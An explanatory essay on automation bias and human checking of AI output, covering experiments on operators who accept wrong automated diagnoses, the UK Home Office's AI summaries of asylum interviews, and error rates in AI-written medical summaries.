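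Even expert readers have trouble judging whether a report meets the standards. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters score the reasoning in 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using a rubric based on Directive 203. Individual raters were unreliable despite training, but the combined scores of several raters were much more reliable. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters per report. Reliable scores still wouldn't reveal a false claim about the cargo, because three raters can agree that a report is well argued without seeing the ship's manifest.

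The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But Schuler notes that CNN found different organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### How to present AI-enriched intelligence

Before the ship incident, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had published two papers on this problem, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* in 2022 and *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* in 2024. The first found that what analysts need in order to trust machine learning appropriately depends on the task, so a tool that sorts documents may need less explanation than one whose output supports a major decision.

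The 2024 study also covered the senior officials who act on the output. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it. The researchers asked people in the national security community how to communicate the limits of "AI-enriched" intelligence, which is intelligence that AI has helped to produce. They concluded that AI was becoming a valuable part of analysis and that neglecting it could mean missing important information. But they found that it adds to the uncertainty already in intelligence work.

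CETaS recommended presenting technical information in layers, so that decision-makers would see the essential limits in plain language and could read further for more detail. It also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, formal accreditation of AI systems, and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions.

For the Chinese ship, the top layer could have been one sentence: "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has confirmed this in the manifest." Commanders could have understood it without knowing anything about language models. Accreditation would have helped less, because a model that performs well in general can still be wrong about one ship. An approval mark might even have made the report more persuasive.

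The CETaS recommendations are sensible, but they come from expert opinion, and the consultations didn't measure whether layered reports lead people to catch more errors. A busy commander may read only the top layer, and an optional briefing is easy to skip when planes are already in the air. The person who writes the top layer also has to know what the model did, and in this case that person was the analyst, who had missed the error.

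### Hadn't analysts always relied on summaries?

Expecting commanders to read manifests would be unrealistic. They have always depended on people to translate intercepts, interpret photographs and condense hundreds of documents, and those people also make mistakes. From this point of view, the chatbot was another fallible source of help, and the failure was an ordinary failure to check its output.

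Such an assistant can be useful. According to Defense One (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster AI-enabled intelligence had made possible missions that special operators couldn't have carried out years ago. An analyst who had to read every source personally would miss some real threats.

An officer who doubted a human translator's summary could telephone the translator and ask for the exact words, or whether another reading was possible. The translator had seen the original, could look at it again, and had a reputation to protect. When an analyst passes on a chatbot's answer without reading the documents, the officer can still telephone the analyst, but the analyst may know no more than what is in the report.

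A case from before the invasion of Iraq weakens this reply somewhat. American agencies relied on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence held him and refused the Americans direct access, so they worked from accounts of German interviews. The presidential commission on the intelligence failure found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated about 100 reports from this one man. People wrote every summary in that chain, yet the analysts who most needed to question him couldn't.

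A chatbot can also be easier to question than a person. It is available at any hour, and a well-designed system can link each claim to a source passage and keep an exact record of what it retrieved. Asking it to defend its answer is much less useful, because it may produce a convincing justification for a false claim. A second answer drawn from the same misread data isn't an independent check, even if it comes from another analyst who put the same documents into the same model.

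The comparison with human summaries is fair, but it doesn't excuse what happened. In the past, readers were protected because somebody in the chain had seen the original and could go back to it. Curveball shows how badly things can go when that isn't possible. The ship's manifest was apparently available all along. Before any planes took off, a staff officer could have asked the analyst which line of it showed the nuclear components. Someone who had read the manifest could have answered in a minute or two, and if the analyst couldn't answer, that would have been a good reason to wait.

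## Experiments in which operators could check the raw data

The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship could apparently have opened the manifest, and the reviewers of the Minab target could have searched for the school online. The public accounts don't show how often people in such jobs look at the evidence or what they notice when they do. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured both in a simulator that logged every reading a person opened.

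### A life-support system with hidden gauges

The simulator, AutoCAMS, imitates the life-support system of a space capsule. Software normally keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Now and then a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, and a red alarm light comes on. The operator has to find the cause and send the right repair order, and the light stays red if the order is wrong. Throughout, the operator must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

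An automated aid names the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can accept its diagnosis or check it against the tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each display stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. The data don't pass through the aid, so they remain correct when its diagnosis is wrong.

The researchers worked out which gauges an operator must read to confirm each diagnosis. A simple fault takes two readings and a harder one takes three or four. The hardest take two readings and two small interventions, in which the operator changes something and watches how the system reacts. The checking score is the share of these steps the operator completes between the alarm and the repair order, so someone who opens three of four necessary gauges scores 75%. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey treat a low score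 as a sign of complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works.

Recording clicks is a better measure than asking people how careful they were. But a click only proves that a gauge was visible, and the experiments showed that this limitation matters.

### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to recognize and repair every fault, and tested them before letting them continue. Fourteen then worked five 40-minute blocks without an aid, while the other 42 had one for three of the five blocks. The aid gave one group only a diagnosis, gave a second group a diagnosis and a list of what to do, and carried out the repair for a third group once they confirmed. The experimenters told all three groups that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and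 that they should check each diagnosis before acting on it.

The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the nineteenth. Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid followed its wrong answer. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the gauges contained enough information for trained students to identify it. The version of the aid made no clear difference. Three groups of 14 each used a different version, and they made five, six and seven errors.

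Most of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis were still checking the gauges. Eleven had opened every gauge they needed, and seven had left something out. On the earlier faults, the students had completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. They did save effort over time, mostly by no longer opening gauges that were useful but not essential. Those whose aid carried out the repairs also tended to skip the test interventions on the hardest faults.

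Students who caught the error spent much longer on each gauge when the readings didn't fit the aid's diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call the second group's behavior "looking-but-not-seeing".

The aid still helped the students with the other faults. They diagnosed nearly all of them correctly, compared with about 91% for the group working alone, and they did so faster. If people went on accepting 43% of the aid's mistakes, it would have to be wrong more than about one time in five before they made more errors with it than without it. But the remaining errors occur in the cases where an organization is relying on the person to catch the aid's mistakes.

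### What the students remembered

A quick glance could also mean that a student noticed the conflict and decided at once to trust the machine. The second experiment tested this by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and asking what the person had seen. All 88 participants were engineering students using the version of the aid that carried out repairs. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, some then saw five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others saw 20.

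Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six had skipped a necessary check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them couldn't correctly report what the gauges had displayed. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall the readings they had checked.

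This supports the idea of looking without seeing, though not conclusively. Participants answered the questions after making their decision, and someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember what they saw to match it. The most important group also had only five people. Still, the first experiment found the same pattern with a different method, and if people had understood the contradictory gauge, it is hard to explain why so many read it at their ordinary speed.

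The table compares the wrong diagnoses in these two experiments with one from an earlier study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey.

| Experiment | People who had the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, completed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 of 18 |
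| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 of 11 |

The rates differ too much for any of them to serve as a general rate at which people miss a machine's errors. The students in the earlier study checked far less, opening about 60% of the relevant gauges, although that measure includes useful gauges as well as essential ones. In that study, the amount of checking was a good predictor of who would catch the wrong diagnosis. People who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant gauges on the previous faults, and people who missed it had opened 49%. In the first 2012 experiment, nearly everyone completed the checks, so the amount of checking didn't predict who would catch the error.

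A log of opened files has the same limitation. If Maven's records showed that a reviewer had opened the right satellite picture of Minab, that would rule out failure to open it as the explanation for the mistake, but not failure to see a school in it.

### Meeting failures in advance

In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once. Over the next two hours, the students who had seen the early failure also completed more of the necessary checks, 97.4% compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

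That is a large effect for a single bad diagnosis, but it depends on few people. If one more student in the experienced group had followed the aid, the difference in errors would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. But an earlier Berlin experiment with 24 participants found an effect in the same direction. Some participants received wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that errors might happen. Those who had experienced the errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. In the test, 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

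Practice with the wrong kind of failure doesn't seem to help much. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their students with an aid that raised no alarm for two out of ten faults. The others were told that failures were possible but never saw one in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had practised. The two groups did about equally well the second time the aid missed a fault, presumably because the students without practice had learned from the first miss.

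When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, the practice made no difference. About three quarters of both groups followed the diagnosis, even though most of them had just seen the same aid miss a fault. They had learned to doubt the aid when it reported no fault, but they still trusted the diagnoses it displayed. This suggests that an exercise with missing IFF replies may teach a ship's crew to question a missing reply without making them more likely to question a wrong label.

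### Does a less condensed display help?

The Berlin aids gave a diagnosis in a few words. People might check more if they first saw something less condensed. *Check the box!* (2023) tested this with 93 people, about 90% of them students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that supposedly ran on AI.

Half of the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant's suitability, and the others saw three ratings, for education, abilities and personality. Both groups could click through to an applicant's background, and from there to the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had planted three mistakes in each task. The dashboard overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification, and it underrated one because it didn't recognize the academic title "Magister". Participants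 could discover these mistakes only by going beyond the first page.

People with the single score spent less time on that page than people with three ratings, 106 seconds compared with 181 in the first task. But they checked the deeper pages about as much and chose about as well. In the first task they picked 4.17 suitable applicants out of five on average, compared with 4.28 for the other group. In the second task the averages were 4.26 and 4.43, and chance could easily explain the difference in both tasks.

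*Check the box!* nevertheless recommends less condensed data as a way to reduce automation bias. Its measurements neither support nor refute that advice. With about 46 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and both groups already averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left limited room for improvement. More importantly, both groups could open the same evidence with a click. The experiment changed only the front page, so it doesn't show what would happen if an organization removed the deeper pages.

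The experiment also varied the instructions. Some participants read that systems like this one make errors and that they had to check all the relevant information. In the first task they opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, while people without the warning opened eight. The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly afterwards but didn't choose measurably better applicants. Telling people that the law made them responsible for the decision had no clear effect on how much they checked.

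Across the whole sample, people who opened more of the evidence chose better. This doesn't prove that checking helped, because the researchers didn't assign people to check more or less. Someone who takes the task seriously may both open more pages and think harder about what is on them.

### When the evidence is right there

In a much larger experiment, participants had little work to do to find the evidence. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. The workers saw ten tables from the reports and either accepted each of the AI's figures or marked it as wrong. The researchers scripted the "AI" so that they could decide which figures would be wrong.

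The researchers randomly varied three conditions: whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether workers could reject a figure with just a click or also had to type in the correct one, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. One week before the task, the researchers had asked the workers about their attitudes to AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey.

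Having to type the correct figure led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions. Typing it takes little work, since anyone who has spotted the error has usually found the right number in the table, but agreeing takes even less. Many real review systems similarly require a written reason for overriding the machine but not for approving its result. Organizations have good reasons to want the explanation, but they should expect fewer objections when they require it. A drop in the override rate after such a rule is introduced is therefore poor evidence that the machine has improved.

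According to the 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, neither the bonus nor the quality of the early suggestions mattered much. The second result seems to conflict with the Berlin finding that one early failure made people more careful. Feedback may explain the difference. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red, so the operator finds out that the aid was mistaken. An online worker who accepts a wrong emissions figure may never learn that it was wrong, and so may not become more careful.

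Workers' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who welcomed automation. Recruiting sceptics as reviewers may help less than this suggests, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and some related trait may explain part of the difference. The error rate also matters. For half of the workers, at least three in ten of the AI's suggestions were wrong. When a machine is wrong only once in a thousand cases, a sceptical reviewer has far fewer errors to find and many more chances to "correct" something that was right.

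Beck and colleagues also raise a problem with adding more reviewers. Organizations often judge checking by how well the reviewers agree, but reviewers who all saw the same suggestion first may agree because they accepted the same mistake. The repeated approvals of the Minab target may have had this weakness.

### Weak and strong automation bias

The term "automation bias" covers different failures in these experiments. Some people never opened the evidence, some opened it without taking it in, and at least one understood it and still followed the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (*Philosophy & Technology*) that such differences matter morally as well as psychologically.

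Jovchevski and colleagues call it *weak automation bias* when people rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of output, without checking contradictory evidence that is easily available. They regard this as a kind of negligence, since the person should have looked. In *strong automation bias*, people have considered the contradictory evidence but still follow the machine, giving its judgment more authority than its performance deserves. The researchers think this undermines both the person's autonomy and the duty to exercise judgment when much is at stake.

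Jovchevski and colleagues count information as within easy reach only if a person with the expertise the job requires can recognize, without unreasonable effort, that it contradicts the machine. They apply this standard to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of possible human targets, which analysts reportedly approved after a few seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to call an F-35 pilot biased for skipping a check that couldn't be completed in the time a fight allows.

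Their main evidence for the strong form is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, both on their own and with an AI's advice. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own view for the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes, about 7% of the total, as automation bias. But an expert who switches doesn't know whether the change will help or harm, so it seems odd to call switching biased only when it fails. The researchers consider a related objection, that a person who isn't confident may be quite rational to defer. They answer that trust is too high when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. That definition is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how often the AI was right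 when it disagreed with the expert, which can't be worked out from a count of the failures alone.

The Berlin results also fit the two categories imperfectly. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment, six showed the weak form and one the strong form. The other four had opened every gauge, so they weren't negligent in the ordinary sense. But they couldn't report the contradiction, so they hadn't knowingly preferred the machine's diagnosis to the evidence. Requiring people to open the evidence would not help these four, nor would telling them to trust their own judgment.

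A better remedy might be to ask for something that only a person who has read the gauge could provide. An operator could enter the nitrogen flow before confirming the repair, and a staff officer could ask the intelligence analyst which line of the manifest mentioned nuclear components. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise favour tools that make people pause and reflect on a recommendation. Judging by the emissions experiment, the extra step should come before both acceptance and rejection, or people will choose whichever option lets them skip it. Even then, they may learn to copy the number without thinking about it, and none of these experiments tested this remedy.

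### Access and attention

None of the experiments removed access to the raw data, so they didn't directly measure how much that access helps. But the way the tasks worked implies that people needed it to identify wrong results. Without the gauges, an AutoCAMS operator would have had no evidence that the nineteenth diagnosis differed from the previous 18. A recruiter who stayed on the dashboard's first page couldn't have known about the missing qualification. Such a person might still reject a wrong result by luck or general suspicion, but would reject correct ones in the same way.

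The experiments measure how far people fall short when they have access to the raw data. The comparison with the group working without an aid is the most useful, because it helps show whether people failed because the evidence was poor or because they used it poorly. From the gauges alone, 13 of 14 people found the fault, but only 24 of 42 found it when a machine had suggested something else, so putting more data on the screen is unlikely to close the gap. If the unaided group had failed too, the gauges or the training would have been the more likely problem.

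### Do the results apply to trained operators?

The people in these studies included engineering students who had spent a day or two on a simulator and online workers who had little to lose when checking emissions tables. Professionals, such as watch officers, know the work better, may have colleagues to ask, and could face an inquiry after a mistake, all of which might make them more careful.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. In a 1992 flight simulator study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that wasn't on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Studies disagree about whether experience helps. In one, less experienced radiologists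 were more likely to follow wrong advice about mammograms, but in another, more experienced pilots more often failed to act when the automation gave no prompt.

The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. The Berlin results don't quite contradict this. Every student there had been told that the aid could be wrong, but that alone wasn't enough. Seeing the aid fail made errors rarer but didn't eliminate them.

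The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to any real job. The pathologists' 7% and the students' 43% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all the pathologists' estimates, including those where the AI was right, while the second covers only a wrong diagnosis. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold in real jobs. For example, a tired caseworker probably dislikes extra typing as much as an online worker does, and may have more cases waiting.

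Length of use is the hardest difference to judge. Manzey and colleagues note that reliance on a real system develops over months and years, while their longest run with the aid lasted about two hours. In that time, they found no sign that a longer run of correct answers made people perform worse. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 of 22 students who had seen no earlier failure followed a wrong one, compared with 6 of 22 after five. This is somewhat reassuring, but an operator whose system has been right every day for three years has had far more opportunity to stop paying attention to the gauges.

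## AI summaries of asylum interviews and patient records

The Berlin students and the emissions checkers worked on invented cases, where researchers had planted the errors and could count them. Government offices and hospitals now use AI summaries of real interviews and records, usually without anyone counting the errors. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, is a partial exception because it published an evaluation of a tool that summarizes asylum interviews before giving the tool to all its asylum caseworkers.

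The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the decision may depend on a single answer, such as whether the police asked for the claimant by name. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a short summary. Caseworkers can still open the transcript, so they have more access to evidence than most of the commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship.

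### The 2024 trial

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in the same two offices. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it, and in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office chose the two offices because they were available, and the evaluators warn that these offices may not be typical.

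Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, taking roughly 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. These figures are based on caseworkers' own reports.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. This was a sensible precaution, but the pilot therefore couldn't show whether caseworkers would have caught those errors themselves.

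Only 26 people answered the survey after the first pilot. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. About six people (23%) weren't fully confident in its contents. The second survey drew six replies, and the evaluators left it out.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved very little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm.

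The evaluators concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions, because a sample from each group passed quality checks at a similar rate. But the trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. Judging by the Home Office's ordinary quality checks, about 6% of asylum decisions are probably wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%, researchers would need to check about 1,200 decisions in each group, and the smaller group logged only 95 cases.

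None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of what influences them, as the Berlin students showed when they looked at the gauges without noticing the conflict.

### What happened after the rollout

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. The next day, the minister Alex Norris said in a written answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department's quality checks cover whether they considered every document (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026).

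Most of what the public knows about the rollout comes from Open Rights Group, a campaign organization that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. It spent six months collecting ministers' answers and official documents, with help from two members of Parliament. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

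Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of these, 22% failed the first review. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is rough because the specialists may have applied different standards.

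In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to withdraw a summary. Illingworth, who read one of the Home Office's disclosures, describes a marking form with a different standard in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). A summary fails if the specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail it. A specialist could still call a very incomplete summary "not useful", but one that reads well and omits a single decisive answer could pass.

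The 203 checks cover about 0.3% of the 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates the Home Office handled in those four months. If each case had a summary and 15% of the summaries were bad, caseworkers received more than 10,000 bad ones. The inbox for reporting problems received seven messages. Even if only 1,000 summaries were bad, caseworkers reported fewer than one in a hundred. They may have noticed many of the others and gone back to the transcript without reporting them, so the reporting rate doesn't measure how many they missed. But managers can't take the low number of reports as a sign that the summaries are accurate.

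Illingworth also argues that the government contradicts itself by claiming that the tool saves 23 minutes of reading and that caseworkers still read everything, because the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, since people can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. But the pilot didn't record which pages caseworkers opened or for how long, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping parts of the transcript.

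There is also little evidence yet that the time saved has sped up the asylum system. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing and policy also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions down.

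In March 2026, lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's own AI guidance. They also thought it might be breaching data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the lawyers think their findings could help claimants challenge decisions. No court appears to have tested these arguments or ruled on the tool.

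Claimants would find it hard to bring such a challenge, because the Home Office doesn't tell them that it used AI on their case. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ruled that the Home Office could withhold material about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The borders inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

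### Invention, distortion and omission

Suppose a claimant says in an interview: "Two policemen came to my brother's house in March. They asked where I was. They had a list with my name on it." A summary could get this wrong in three ways, each needing a different check.

| Error | What the summary does | How a caseworker could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | States that the claimant hired a lawyer | Search the transcript for any mention of a lawyer |
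| Distortion | States that the police came to the claimant's own house | Find the passage and compare it with the summary |
| Omission | Leaves out the list of names | Read the whole transcript, or ask someone who knows what the claimant said |

Inventions are the easiest errors to find because the caseworker can search the transcript for what the summary states. But a search for "lawyer" that finds nothing doesn't prove that the claimant never mentioned one, because the interpreter may have said "advocate" or "legal office".

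The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim, citing a July 2021 policy note as evidence that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that, in a recent appeal, the judge looked for the note and concluded that it had apparently never existed. The judge thought the references had hallmarks of AI-written text. The Home Office didn't respond to that point, but later produced an unpublished note that was much less reassuring about Morocco. A person may have cited the wrong document, and nothing connects the case to the summary tool, but anyone who had tried to open the note before sending the refusal would have discovered the problem.

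A quick search can miss distortions in a summary. A caseworker who searches for "police" and "March" will find the right passage, but may take the matching words as confirmation without noticing whose house it was. The distortion can be as small as a missing "I think" or a changed date, and a changed date can make an honest asylum seeker appear inconsistent.

References to the transcript don't help a reader find an omission. Every sentence in the summary may have a correct reference, but none of those references leads to the omitted list of names. Checking the summary line by line can confirm only what it includes.

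Omissions can also hide contradictions. If the claimant says "March" on one page and "April" on another, a summary that gives only "March" reports one answer accurately, but the caseworker loses the chance to ask about the difference, which might have been an interpreter's mistake or a real weakness in the claim.

Unlike most readers of summaries, caseworkers have often conducted the interview themselves. In the borders inspector's 2025 survey, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer normally also decides the claim. The interviewer may remember the list of names, and that memory is an independent channel for checking the summary. It gets weaker as the wait between interview and decision grows, or if the interviewer leaves and a colleague takes over the file.

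### How often medical summaries go wrong

Medical researchers have measured these errors more closely. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 clinical notes written by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, with transcripts of the consultations. Writing these notes resembles summarising asylum interviews, since both tasks begin with a recorded conversation between a doctor or official and someone who needs help.

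The doctors found 191 invented sentences among the 12,999 in the notes (1.5%), and 1,712 sentences among the 49,590 in the transcripts (3.5%) that the notes should have covered but didn't. They rated 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. Because omissions were so much more common, there were still more major omissions (286) than major inventions (84).

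These percentages are per sentence, which makes them look small. Across the 450 notes, there was one invented sentence for every two or three notes and about two major omissions for every three. Better prompts reduced the errors considerably, and with the best ones Asgari and colleagues brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people.

Results were worse with actual hospital records. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency visits. Reviewers found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, invented material in 42% and omissions of clinically relevant information in 47%. Only a third had no errors. The reviewers thought most of the errors were unlikely to do much harm. Newer models would probably do better, but organizations don't always use the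 newest model, as the Home Office's tool shows.

In hospitals, as at the Home Office, a professional is supposed to catch the model's errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., npj Digital Medicine, 2025) describes a test of this on a related task. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated inbox using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors.

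Each of the four drafts contained an error that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed. Depending on the draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it unedited. So at least four doctors per draft edited the text, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting, but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful reviewers.

The doctors knew medicine and had more reason to care about the answer than an online worker checking emissions tables. But there were only 20 of them, and they were in a simulation with no patient at risk. The miss rate also can't show whether drafts make replies worse overall, since doctors also make mistakes when they write their own replies.

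### What tired readers miss in a full file

A caseworker who never sees a summary can also miss the list of names by losing concentration on page 38. A fair evaluation has to compare the tool with how people perform when they have only the full file.

That record was poor before the tool. The borders inspector, John Tuckett, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, 40% had significant errors but probably the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong. The summary tool can't explain these results, because only 6 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspector's survey question had used it. Inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers had failed to explore important facts and had recorded and assessed others badly.

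The caseworkers were also under a lot of pressure. In the survey, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 70% wanted to leave within a year, for reasons including exhaustion, stress and poor mental health. Tired caseworkers probably overlook more in a transcript, though Tuckett didn't measure this.

An older hospital experiment gives more direct support for condensing a file. In 2011, Ahmed and colleagues had 20 intensive-care doctors answer questions about patients using either the standard electronic record, which held about 1,000 data points per patient, or a selective display of the 100 or so most useful. Doctors worked faster with the selective display and found the task less demanding. The median number of errors per doctor was 2 with the standard record and 0.5 with the selective display.

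That large improvement came from removing 90% of the data. But clinicians had decided in advance which numbers mattered, and the display copied them directly from the record, so it couldn't show an invented blood pressure reading. A language model selects information separately for each case and rewords it, so its summary may save the same effort but introduce errors that the display could not.

Human summaries also contain errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, another 2025 study, by Williams and colleagues, compared AI and doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers found an average of 2.9 errors per AI summary and 1.8 per doctor's summary, and rated their overall quality about the same. A hospital might reasonably accept the additional errors if using AI gives doctors more time with patients, provided that someone catches the dangerous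 ones.

Withdrawing an official tool might also lead some people to use unofficial ones. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had inappropriately used ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office can at least sample and correct the summaries from its own tool.

### Do citations solve the problem?

The obvious improvement is for summaries to include references to the transcript. The Home Office evaluators said the designers could revisit the decision to leave them out, and it's unclear whether the version now in use has them. References would make distortions much easier to find, because the caseworker could go straight to the relevant passage. They would also expose inventions when the cited passage is about something else.

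A reference only helps if it supports the statement. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) found that even when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported. A summary tool should do better, because pointing to a line in one transcript is easier than finding a good source on the web. Software can also check that a quoted line exists, but it's harder to check that the line means what the summary claims.

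Readers also have to open the references. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. Someone looking up a recipe has little reason to check the sources, so this figure is a poor guide to how a caseworker behaves. The participants in the recruitment experiment, who had a decision to make, opened many of the detailed pages.

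Professionals also have limited time for checking. If a summary makes 30 statements and each takes 45 seconds to check, a caseworker needs about 23 minutes to check them all, which is all the time the tool saved in the pilot. It makes more sense to check the few statements the decision depends on. A caseworker who is about to refuse a claim because two dates conflict should open the passages cited for both dates.

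None of this reveals what the summary omitted. Finding omissions would require references from the transcript to the summary. The software could show the transcript with the passages used in the summary in grey and the rest in black, so that the caseworker could skim what the model had left out. The line about the list of names would then be a little easier to notice, although it might be surrounded by many pages of greetings and repeated questions. Caseworkers could also write down the three or four most important facts straight after the interview, before seeing any summary, and later check whether the summary included them.

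The claimant is best placed to notice what the summary leaves out. Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary that the caseworker reads. Showing it to them would take time and often a translator, and some might try to add new claims. The caseworker could guard against this by asking them to show where the missing fact appears in the transcript. A claimant who remembers mentioning the list of names could probably find the page.

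## Judging answers about a text the judge cannot read

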